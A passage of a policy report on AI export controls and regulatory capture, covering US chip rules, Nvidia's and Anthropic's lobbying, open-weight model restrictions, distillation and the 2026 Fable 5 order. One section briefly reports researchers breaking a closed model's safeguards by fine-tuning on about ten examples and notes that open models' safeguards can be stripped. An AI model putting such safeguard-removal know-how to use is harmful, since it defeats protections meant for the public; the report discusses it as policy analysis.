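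Critics thought the administration was taking too great a risk for the money. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the fear that conditional sales with revenue sharing could lead American companies to finance the Chinese AI that replaces them.

BIS issued the H200 rule without first asking for public comments, which export control law allows. It did the same with the November 2026 rule, though it invited comments afterwards. Companies can therefore make their whole case in private, which makes lobbying for looser or tighter chip controls hard to trace.

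### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to this gap in the controls. On 19 November BIS narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

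The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Chinese companies or others with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or about 95 servers with eight chips each, would exceed the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 would be enough. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among connected buildings.

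This is a low limit. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that make a model "frontier" under the state laws. The rule therefore affects companies that train much smaller models and those that only run an existing model for many users.

A data centre that already serves Chinese customers above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future chip purchases. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. This exemption sensibly spares ordinary business, but the same chips can train a language model, so the data centre has to find out how its customer is using them.

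The rule also adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up with someone not allowed to have them. Companies are exempt from this requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. They still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

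The rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, but its exemption for US-headquartered companies gives them a similar advantage. The exemption is more even-handed among American companies, because a small cloud company qualifies as easily as Microsoft does. Foreign companies are treated less evenly than before. The Diffusion Rule would have let a trustworthy foreign company earn national status by meeting the same security requirements, but a Singaporean company cannot earn the new exemption and has to apply for a licence.

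### Who gains and who loses

When chip factories cannot meet demand, a ban on sales to China mainly transfers money from the chip seller to American buyers. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and sells them all for $40,000 each, 80 to Americans and 20 to Chinese companies. If the government bans the Chinese sales, Nvidia has to lower its price until Americans want all 100, say to $35,000. Its revenue falls by $500,000. American buyers gain about $450,000, mostly because the 80 chips they were already buying cost $5,000 less each. If Nvidia can adjust its output, it may make fewer chips instead, and American buyers would gain little.

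An American AI developer can therefore profit from chip controls because it may get chips sooner and more cheaply, and because its Chinese competitors may have worse models to sell. The table shows the likely direction of each rule's effects, compared with the situation just before that rule.

| | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | H200 rule, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
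| US model developers | Gain | Lose a little | Gain |
| Nvidia and other US chip sellers | Lose | Gain | Lose |
| Large US cloud firms | Gain on foreign rivals, with limits of their own | Little change | Gain in five countries, lose some Chinese customers |
| Small US cloud firms | Lose ground to large ones | Little change | As for large firms, with heavier checks for their size |
| Cloud firms outside the US and its close allies | Lose | Little change | Lose, especially in the five countries |
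| Chinese model developers | Lose | Gain | Lose |
| Chinese chipmakers | Gain customers | Lose some customers | Gain customers, lose access to foreign factories |

Nvidia's losses are the easiest to see. In the year to January 2025, it reported $17 billion in revenue from China, about 13 percent of its total. In October 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. But while demand exceeded supply, the company could offset some of the lost revenue by selling many of the same chips to other customers.

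The 2026 rule quickly affected cloud companies in Southeast Asia. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite reports that Nvidia had told the companies that build its AI servers to stop supplying Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They add that banks put loans for related projects on hold, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They estimate that the rule affects at least $11 billion in trade. SemiAnalysis separately counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The two figures probably overlap, so they should not be added together. Some of the delayed business may resume once companies have licences.

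Nvidia has also imposed restrictions of its own that fall mainly on smaller foreign companies. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that overseas cloud partners must now reserve 51 percent of their capacity for customers outside China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes a plan to check the location of chips at non-US "neoclouds", young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. These checks may well reduce diversion, but they also make an American cloud provider easier to deal with than a foreign one.

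Some of the Chinese business could move to the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres on American soil and use them from abroad. The chips in those data centres stay in the country, so they are not exported. If the government continues to allow this, American landlords and cloud companies may win customers that Malaysian ones have lost.

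How much American model developers have gained so far is less clear. Downing reports that both of China's sources of Nvidia chips, renting them abroad and buying the permitted ones, were running short in November 2026. But Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated Chinese AI models level with those of the G7 and its partners that August, even though they rated the G7 side dominant in both chips and cloud computing. Nearly four years of controls had not given American developers a commanding lead. One reason may be that restricted chips still reach China. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. That would be roughly a million chips if each needed about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

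Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei may gain the most from American controls, although, like Europe's satellite makers, they did not ask for the American law that benefits them. The controls greatly reduce competition from Nvidia in their home market, which China's government would otherwise have to do with import restrictions. But their gains are limited by their ability to produce good chips, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

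### Nvidia accuses Anthropic

In April 2025, two weeks before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, Anthropic called for keeping the rule's basic approach and for stricter enforcement against smuggling. It argued that America's lead in AI depended on its lead in computing power. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" and dismissed some of its smuggling stories as "tall tales". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company".

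Nvidia was right that Anthropic stood to benefit. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys enormous amounts of computing power, and one of its main investors, Amazon, was among the companies best placed to become a universal trusted operator. But Nvidia's complaint did not address whether the controls would make the United States safer. Nvidia's argument that China has half the world's AI researchers suggests that controls may not work. That is a serious objection, whether or not Anthropic has a commercial interest.

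Anthropic's position has also had downsides for the company. Anthropic relies partly on Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it, so Anthropic has good reasons not to annoy Nvidia. In September 2026, Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association, over three bills on chips. Curi (2026) reports in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that ITI had asked Congress to remove all three from the annual defence bill.

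The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving sensitive chip exports to adversaries, and would give Congress time to review them. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips. The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI said the bills would weaken American companies abroad.

ITI's members include Google and OpenAI, which also compete with Chinese developers. If chip controls were mainly a way to protect American models from competition, these companies should want them as much as Anthropic does. ITI's position is therefore some evidence against the idea that American AI developers in general are behind the controls. But a trade association's position does not prove what each member thinks, and Google also has to consider its cloud business and its own chips.

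The bills also have supporters who sell no AI models, including the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass, according to Curi. All three bills passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with bipartisan support. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a Senate committee that export controls were important for economic and national security (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Officials and security experts would probably have pressed for controls without Anthropic, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic captured anyone.

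### Nvidia's own lobbying

Nvidia's interest in weaker controls is at least as direct as Anthropic's interest in stronger ones. In the spring of 2025, Huang met the House Foreign Affairs Committee and warned that the Diffusion Rule would force Nvidia to "retreat from the rest of the world", as the controls had already forced it to do in China. Like Anthropic, he made a national security argument that also suited his company, saying that Huawei would build the world's AI infrastructure if American companies left.

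Within weeks BIS had dropped the Diffusion Rule, and within a year Nvidia could apply to sell China a chip that BIS had previously refused to license. Nvidia clearly wanted these changes, and Huang lobbied for them. But foreign governments and other companies had also protested against the Diffusion Rule, and the new administration wanted to undo much of what the last one had done. To call the changes corrosive capture, a critic would need evidence that Nvidia's lobbying made the difference and that the public was worse off.

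The clearest suspicion of capture concerns enforcement. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, came under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that put its chip deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. According to reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department also delayed a decision for months on adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November 2026, after the reports had become public.

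If the reports are right, this looks more like capture than anything Anthropic has done on chips. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers how officials apply a law as well as what it says, and here an agency apparently stopped enforcing a rule after hearing from the company that profited from the sales. But the timing does not prove that the company's contact caused the pause. A supplier's lawyer may have a legitimate reason to contact an agency about a customer, and officials also had a diplomatic reason to wait because the administration was preparing for a meeting with China's leader. Congress should ask for BIS's internal records, which are likely to show who ordered the pause, what reason they gave, and whether staff had already recommended listing the customer.

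The legal rental business calls for a different judgment, because Nvidia did not create the regulatory gap that allows it, though the company profited from that gap and may have helped to keep it open. BIS had said twice that remote access was not an export, long before Nvidia had any reason to lobby about AI chips in Malaysia. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, answers similar criticism by arguing that the US government chose this system, and for good reasons.

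The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Taking a rule away from an agency that one company may have influenced can be a useful defence against capture, but here it also meant that the officials who know most about chip controls had less say in the details.

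### How much difference the controls could make

The case for controls rests on what China would do with more computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a common view in Washington that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will have a lasting advantage. In this view, controls on China and investment at home would widen America's lead in computing power until it builds AGI.

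Rhodium Group's December 2026 study compares two policies. In the *transactional* scenario, the government lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the largest American cloud companies. In the *strict* scenario, it enforces the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The study models each scenario with both slow and fast growth in China's own chip production. The table shows the projected 2030 ratio of computing capacity installed in the United States to all the capacity available to Chinese companies.

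| Policy | Slow growth in Chinese chip production | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy looks better for the United States in both columns, but the comparison assumes that American policy does not affect which column China ends up in. Huang argues that it does, because controls push China to make its own chips. If he is right, the choice might be between a transactional policy with slow growth and a strict one with fast growth, and both lead to a fivefold gap in 2030. On these numbers, the effect Huang describes could cancel the benefit of strict controls by then, but would not make them backfire.

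Strict controls have more effect in the short run. Rhodium Group estimates that they would widen the gap from 6 times to 12 times in 2027, compared with a peak of 7 times under the transactional policy. How much this matters depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic and its allies think the next few years may decide who leads, which would make even a temporary gap very valuable. Huang sees self-improvement as a normal part of AI development. If he is right, a few years' advantage is less valuable and the lost sales matter more.

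Both scenarios assume that the government stops smuggling and unregulated remote access, which it has so far failed to do. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is more likely than either. The estimates also measure the number of chips, not how they are used. The Chinese models that Goujon and colleagues rated highly came from companies with far less computing power than their American competitors, so a 12-fold gap in chips does not mean a 12-fold gap in ability.

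The transactional policy would also distribute the gains differently. Large American cloud companies would have Chinese customers who could not legally rent as much American computing power elsewhere, and Nvidia would still sell the chips. American model developers would face stronger Chinese competitors. Strict controls are therefore not in the commercial interest of every American AI company, and the richest ones might do better without them.

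### Security, safety and profit

With most safety rules, a legislature can reduce the gain to established firms by exempting small competitors or helping them comply. This does not work for chip controls, because the same chips can train a model for planning cyberattacks and a model that competes with Claude or ChatGPT. A control that stops the first will usually hinder the second, so American developers will profit from any effective control, whatever its purpose. Anthropic's gain is therefore almost no evidence of why the controls exist.

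Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a disagreement over export controls that can be explained without reference to any particular company. Supporters of tighter controls think computing power may shape the future military balance and accept the economic cost. Opponents fear that broad restrictions will speed up China's self-reliance and weaken American companies without a measurable gain in security. Officials cannot observe the weapons or cyberattacks that the controls prevented, so both sides can hold their views in good faith for a long time.

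Anthropic also supports the controls on safety grounds, arguing that American developers can slow down only if China does too. This argument fails unless American developers then slow down. If they use their lead to go faster instead, the controls may still serve national security and will certainly serve the developers' profits, but they can't be justified by this safety argument. An AI company that cites safety should therefore be willing to accept binding limits on itself as well as limits on China's chips. Nvidia's claim that selling chips keeps China dependent has a similar weakness, because dependence is useful only if the United States is prepared to cut off the supply, and Nvidia has opposed doing so.

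Commercial motives are easier to detect in the details of a rule than in its general aim. A limit on how much computing power Chinese companies can rent follows directly from the security argument. A promise to fill American orders first has less to do with security and obviously benefits American buyers. The exemption for US-headquartered companies in the five countries has some security basis, since American officials can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But it covers even a careless American operator while excluding a careful Singaporean one. A rule meant only to prevent diversion would exempt any company that could show its chips were secure.

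## Export controls and access limits on AI models

Limits on chip sales slow the training of future models but don't restrict models that already exist. Governments have therefore also tried to control models directly, which divides the industry differently than chip limits do. Companies that sell access to closed models could gain from limits on models that others give away, while Nvidia and many smaller firms want those models to circulate freely.

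### Why models are harder to control than chips

Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and a smuggler has to move thousands of them to fill a large data centre. A trained model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that thieves could copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. One theft is enough, because the thief can make more copies. Chip controls still help a little, because running a stolen model takes computing power.

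A developer can let foreigners use its model by sending the weights to a data centre abroad, by publishing them, or by keeping them and selling access over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). Of these, only publishing the weights is irreversible.

### The short life of ECCN 4E091

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its limits on chips, added an entry to the US control list for the weights of the most advanced closed models, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, the figure that several state laws later used. According to the law firm King & Spalding, sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, and the rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. LexBlog reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would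 have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for companies headquartered in close allies.

The rule required no licence for open-weight models, which BIS said was consistent with its general practice, and put no new limits on API access. So a developer would have needed permission to store its best model in a Brazilian data centre, but could have published the same model worldwide, including in China. The exemption for open-weight models made more sense in early 2025, when the best open models were well behind the best closed ones.

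The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, so nobody found out how the licence would have worked. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster explains.

The rule's design is some evidence against capture by closed-model companies, because it regulated their models and left competing open models alone. A company trying to suppress open models would want the reverse. However, the burden on closed-model companies was light, because they earn their money from access to their models, which stayed unrestricted, and they seldom want to give anyone their weights. The rule might also have hurt some of their foreign competitors. A developer in the Gulf that trained a large closed model on American-designed chips would have needed American permission to send its own weights abroad.

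The exemption is therefore good evidence against the claim that closed-model companies used the Diffusion Rule to restrict open models. It is weaker evidence about their influence on other parts of the rule, because BIS was following its usual practice and may never have seriously considered controlling published weights.

### What free models cost closed developers

Users can run and modify an open-weight model without paying for a company's interface, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* reports that businesses facing high bills for closed models are increasingly considering open ones.

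Suppose a closed model's work on some task is worth $10 to a business. An open model's slightly worse work is worth $8, and running it on rented chips costs $3. The business gains $5 by using the open model, so the closed developer can charge at most $5. If the government bans the open model, the closed developer can charge up to $10. As with a costly safety rule, the developer's gain does not depend on how real the danger is.

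The issue became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

The companies that objected also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits when good models are free and people run more of them. On 24 July it published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

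### What the closed-model companies asked for

Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks and other critics answered that such warnings could lead to regulatory capture by making it harder for competitors to release models. OpenAI said it supported open models within a national framework but did not explain how that would work.

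OpenAI and Google, two of the largest closed-model companies, then signed the letter. This is some evidence that restricting open models is not the main aim of every such company, but it is weak because they risked little by signing. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that they joined only after their absence had become the focus of attention, and the letter opposes only "premature restrictions", which leaves room to support later ones.

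Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He conceded that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would not stop terrorists or foreign armies, who would ignore it. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against companies that train on American models' outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

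Smaller companies that build on open models worried more about a ban than about testing. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, who called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for researchers, who can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. Masnick thinks Anthropic's alternatives would remove most of what makes open models useful.

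Whether Masnick is right about testing depends on what a model must do to pass. If a regulator tests only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, an open model can pass and then lose its safeguards a day later. If the developer must prove that nobody can remove the safeguards, no capable open model is likely to pass. A more sensible test measures what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Developers could then release a model without dangerous abilities in open or closed form, but would need effective controls to release one with them. For models with dangerous abilities, the test would still favour closed developers, who can monitor their customers, but it would do so for a real safety reason. A company seeking an advantage would try to get the threshold for dangerous abilities set too low.

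Amodei partly admits another problem with his proposal when he says that testing would have to be global and include China's government. Until then, an American law could not stop Moonshot from publishing an untested model. It could only stop law-abiding American businesses from using the model, and Amodei had explained why that would not stop an attacker. A purely national testing law would bind American open-weight developers and protect American closed ones from Chinese competition, but much of the danger would remain. The same is true of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's demand that Chinese models meet the same standards as American models, since detailed American standards did not yet exist.

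### Training on a competitor's outputs

*Distillation* is the training of one AI model on another's answers. A developer might ask a strong model millions of questions and teach a cheaper one to imitate the answers. Amodei wrote that this takes far less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office saw Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. The White House had accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

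The letter's signatories replied that distillation is a common and legitimate way to improve and test models. They accepted that some companies extract value from closed models unlawfully, but wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it. Amodei said he wanted the same thing, so the two sides' stated positions are closer than the publicity suggests.

They could still disagree over the remedy. A government could punish the company that harvested the answers, for example by cutting off its chips or suing it. Or it could treat the resulting model as stolen goods and forbid anyone to use it, which would hurt an American start-up that had built a product on the model without copying anything. Advocates of open models told Axios that a broad theft rule could also catch independently built models. The developers of those models would have trouble proving their innocence, because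 the public internet is full of AI-written text.

The case for stopping distillation is mostly commercial and strategic. A closed developer spends heavily on a model and does not want a competitor to sell a cheap imitation. The complaint is fair, like a patent holder's, but it has little to do with whether the imitation is dangerous. If the government restricts distillation for this reason, the public should judge the rule as protection for an investment and ask how much protection developers need to keep investing.

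### The case for holding some models back

Nobody can recall a published model, which is a good safety reason to treat a few releases differently. If testers discover six months after an open release that the model can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, the danger lasts until the world has a defence. Amodei thinks developing one would take several years at best, and compares the task to the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed release of the same model.

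The letter's signatories concede this risk but answer that defenders need capable models too, and that many outside researchers will find faults that a single company would miss. This argument is persuasive for cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw in a program can fix it and distribute the fix. It is much less persuasive for biology, because nobody can quickly fix a weakness in billions of immune systems. The case for restriction is strongest for the most capable models with dangerous biological skills, and it does not justify restricting the smaller models that most businesses use.

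Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya reach a similar conclusion in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. They find Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but think restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. They would regulate what a model can do instead of whether it is open.

### Can restriction make people less safe?

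In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models can leave regulators seeing less of what people do with AI. Most countries have too few chips to train an advanced model, and many have too few to run one at scale. Open weights let them adapt a model that someone else has trained. If rich countries restrict these models and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, or suppliers outside Western rules.

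Some of the evidence comes from chip controls, where Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Another source is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made anyone less safe. A rule that stops nine users may still be worth having even if a tenth evades it in secret. The survey is also only loosely comparable, since secretly using a chatbot at work is different from running an open-weight model out of the regulator's sight. Gomes claims only that restriction *may* displace risk. That is quite plausible for models already in circulation, which people will keep copying regardless of the law, but much less plausible for a model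 that its developer has never released, because users have no copy to turn to.

Gomes also disputes that closed models are safe from tampering. Developers often let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In one experiment Gomes describes, researchers broke a closed OpenAI model's safeguards this way with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The developer of a closed model can inspect the examples and refuse the job, but only if it notices the problem. Gomes grants that anyone can also strip the safeguards from an open model. Gomes would rather build checks into the chips that run models, though this would help only once such chips were widely used.

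### Export controls as a way to discipline AI companies

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which had supported export controls, to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone to ensure compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

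Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only spoken evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other companies' models could find the same minor software flaws. An administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department lifted the order after about three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

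In October an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI labs in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent. By his account, Anthropic had refused to pull back a model whose safeguards someone had broken, and was under export controls within two hours. He was also suspicious of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their competitors do not do it first.

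Michael suspects a form of regulatory capture, but his own example is evidence against it. A company that controlled the export system would not have lost its two best models for three weeks. Anthropic may still have influenced other rules, and a different administration might have treated it better. Any company that promotes a broad power takes a risk, because it cannot choose who will use that power or for what. Officials who use a security power to keep companies "in line" can also use it to punish a company that has merely annoyed them.

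Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. This helps explain why its draft bill in October sent such decisions to a court. The shutdown also strengthened the commercial case for open weights, since no government order can switch off a model that a business runs on its own computers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that Anthropic did not sign the letter, although it had argued much the same case when officials pulled Fable 5.

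### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information networks. Companies could still export technologies in the restricted part of the list if they followed the rules.

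AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not selling access through an API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

| | ECCN 4E091 (never enforced) | June 2026 order to Anthropic | China's draft |
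|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights sent abroad | Licence needed above 10^26 operations | Foreign nationals barred from using two named models | Banned or licensed if the technology is listed |
| Published weights | No licence | Not affected | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for open-source exports |
| API access | Free | Barred for foreign nationals | Not covered |

The Chinese draft and ECCN 4E091 are surprisingly alike, given that the leading American developers mostly sell closed models while China's best-known models are open. Both leave API access unrestricted and do not control files that anyone can already download. Practical limits probably explain this better than lobbying does, although both governments also had a commercial reason to let their companies keep selling access abroad.

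The 2025 rule would have let an American developer publish a new model without a licence, whereas the draft might require a Chinese developer to get one if the model contained listed technology. If Chinese officials were slow to approve such releases, fewer free models would reach the rest of the world. American sellers of closed models would then benefit from a Chinese law they did not help write.

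## How to test a charge of capture and design rules against it

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture against an AI company. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). His two-sentence post did not name a bill, clause or official.

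### What Sacks and Anthropic offered as evidence

Sacks was replying to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), an essay that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published the day before. Clark explains in it that his worry does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. AI models show signs of "situational awareness", some grasp of what they are and what is happening to them, and Clark takes this as a symptom of something complicated inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. Lee noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that Clark was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

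The essay is poor evidence for the charge. On policy, it urged people in the industry to spend less time pressing their own theories of how AI might go wrong and more time listening to labour groups and religious leaders. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Governor Newsom had signed the month before, is better evidence.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei rebutted the charge and presented his views as close to Vice President JD Vance's, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups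 because they were among its most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, at least for that law. The point about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that buy access to Claude are mostly not the ones that might train a competing model. A barrier against potential competitors would leave those customers with fewer suppliers to choose from.

Sacks exaggerated in calling Anthropic "principally responsible", since state legislatures were also working on deepfakes and automated hiring, issues they had little need for Anthropic to raise. But he was closer to the truth about Anthropic's role in state AI safety laws than he could have shown at the time. Amodei said in December 2026 that the company had pushed for stronger bills in five states and played a key role in the Illinois law. Whether that amounts to capture depends on what those laws do.

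Sacks had interests too. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) says that treating talk of safety as a commercial tactic is a convenient line for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. That is probably right, but it doesn't refute Sacks, just as Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute Clark.

### What proof of capture requires

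Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to give a falsifiable account of the public interest and to show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

To meet this standard, Sacks would have had to say what the public needed from AI law, for example a single light federal rule, and defend that view against people who think the danger calls for more. He would also have had to show that a particular state law was worse than what he proposed, and that the legislature would have passed something better without Anthropic. In his post, he asserted Anthropic's intent and influence and assumed everything else.

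The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. On this view, an industry has captured an agency when its pressure makes the agency serve the industry at the expense of the statute's purpose. This test would work for the allegation that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed after hearing from Nvidia, because the law on chip exports already existed. Most AI disputes are about what the statute should say, so the test does not work for them, and the accuser has to argue about costs and benefits, including how likely a catastrophe is.

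Accusers often skip all this and point to who gained. Stigler encouraged this by writing that the "truly intended effects" of a policy should be deduced from its actual effects. But the economist Roger Noll warned that anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some, because any regulation moves money around. Carpenter and Moss cite safety standards for cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and presumed that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but the firms could also have given up because changing any federal rule is difficult, or because the public liked the standard.

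*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), a chapter in the same book, adds that an industry and the public sometimes want the same thing. That seems to have happened in 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Later scholars blamed established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the records and found essentially no evidence of improper influence by the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

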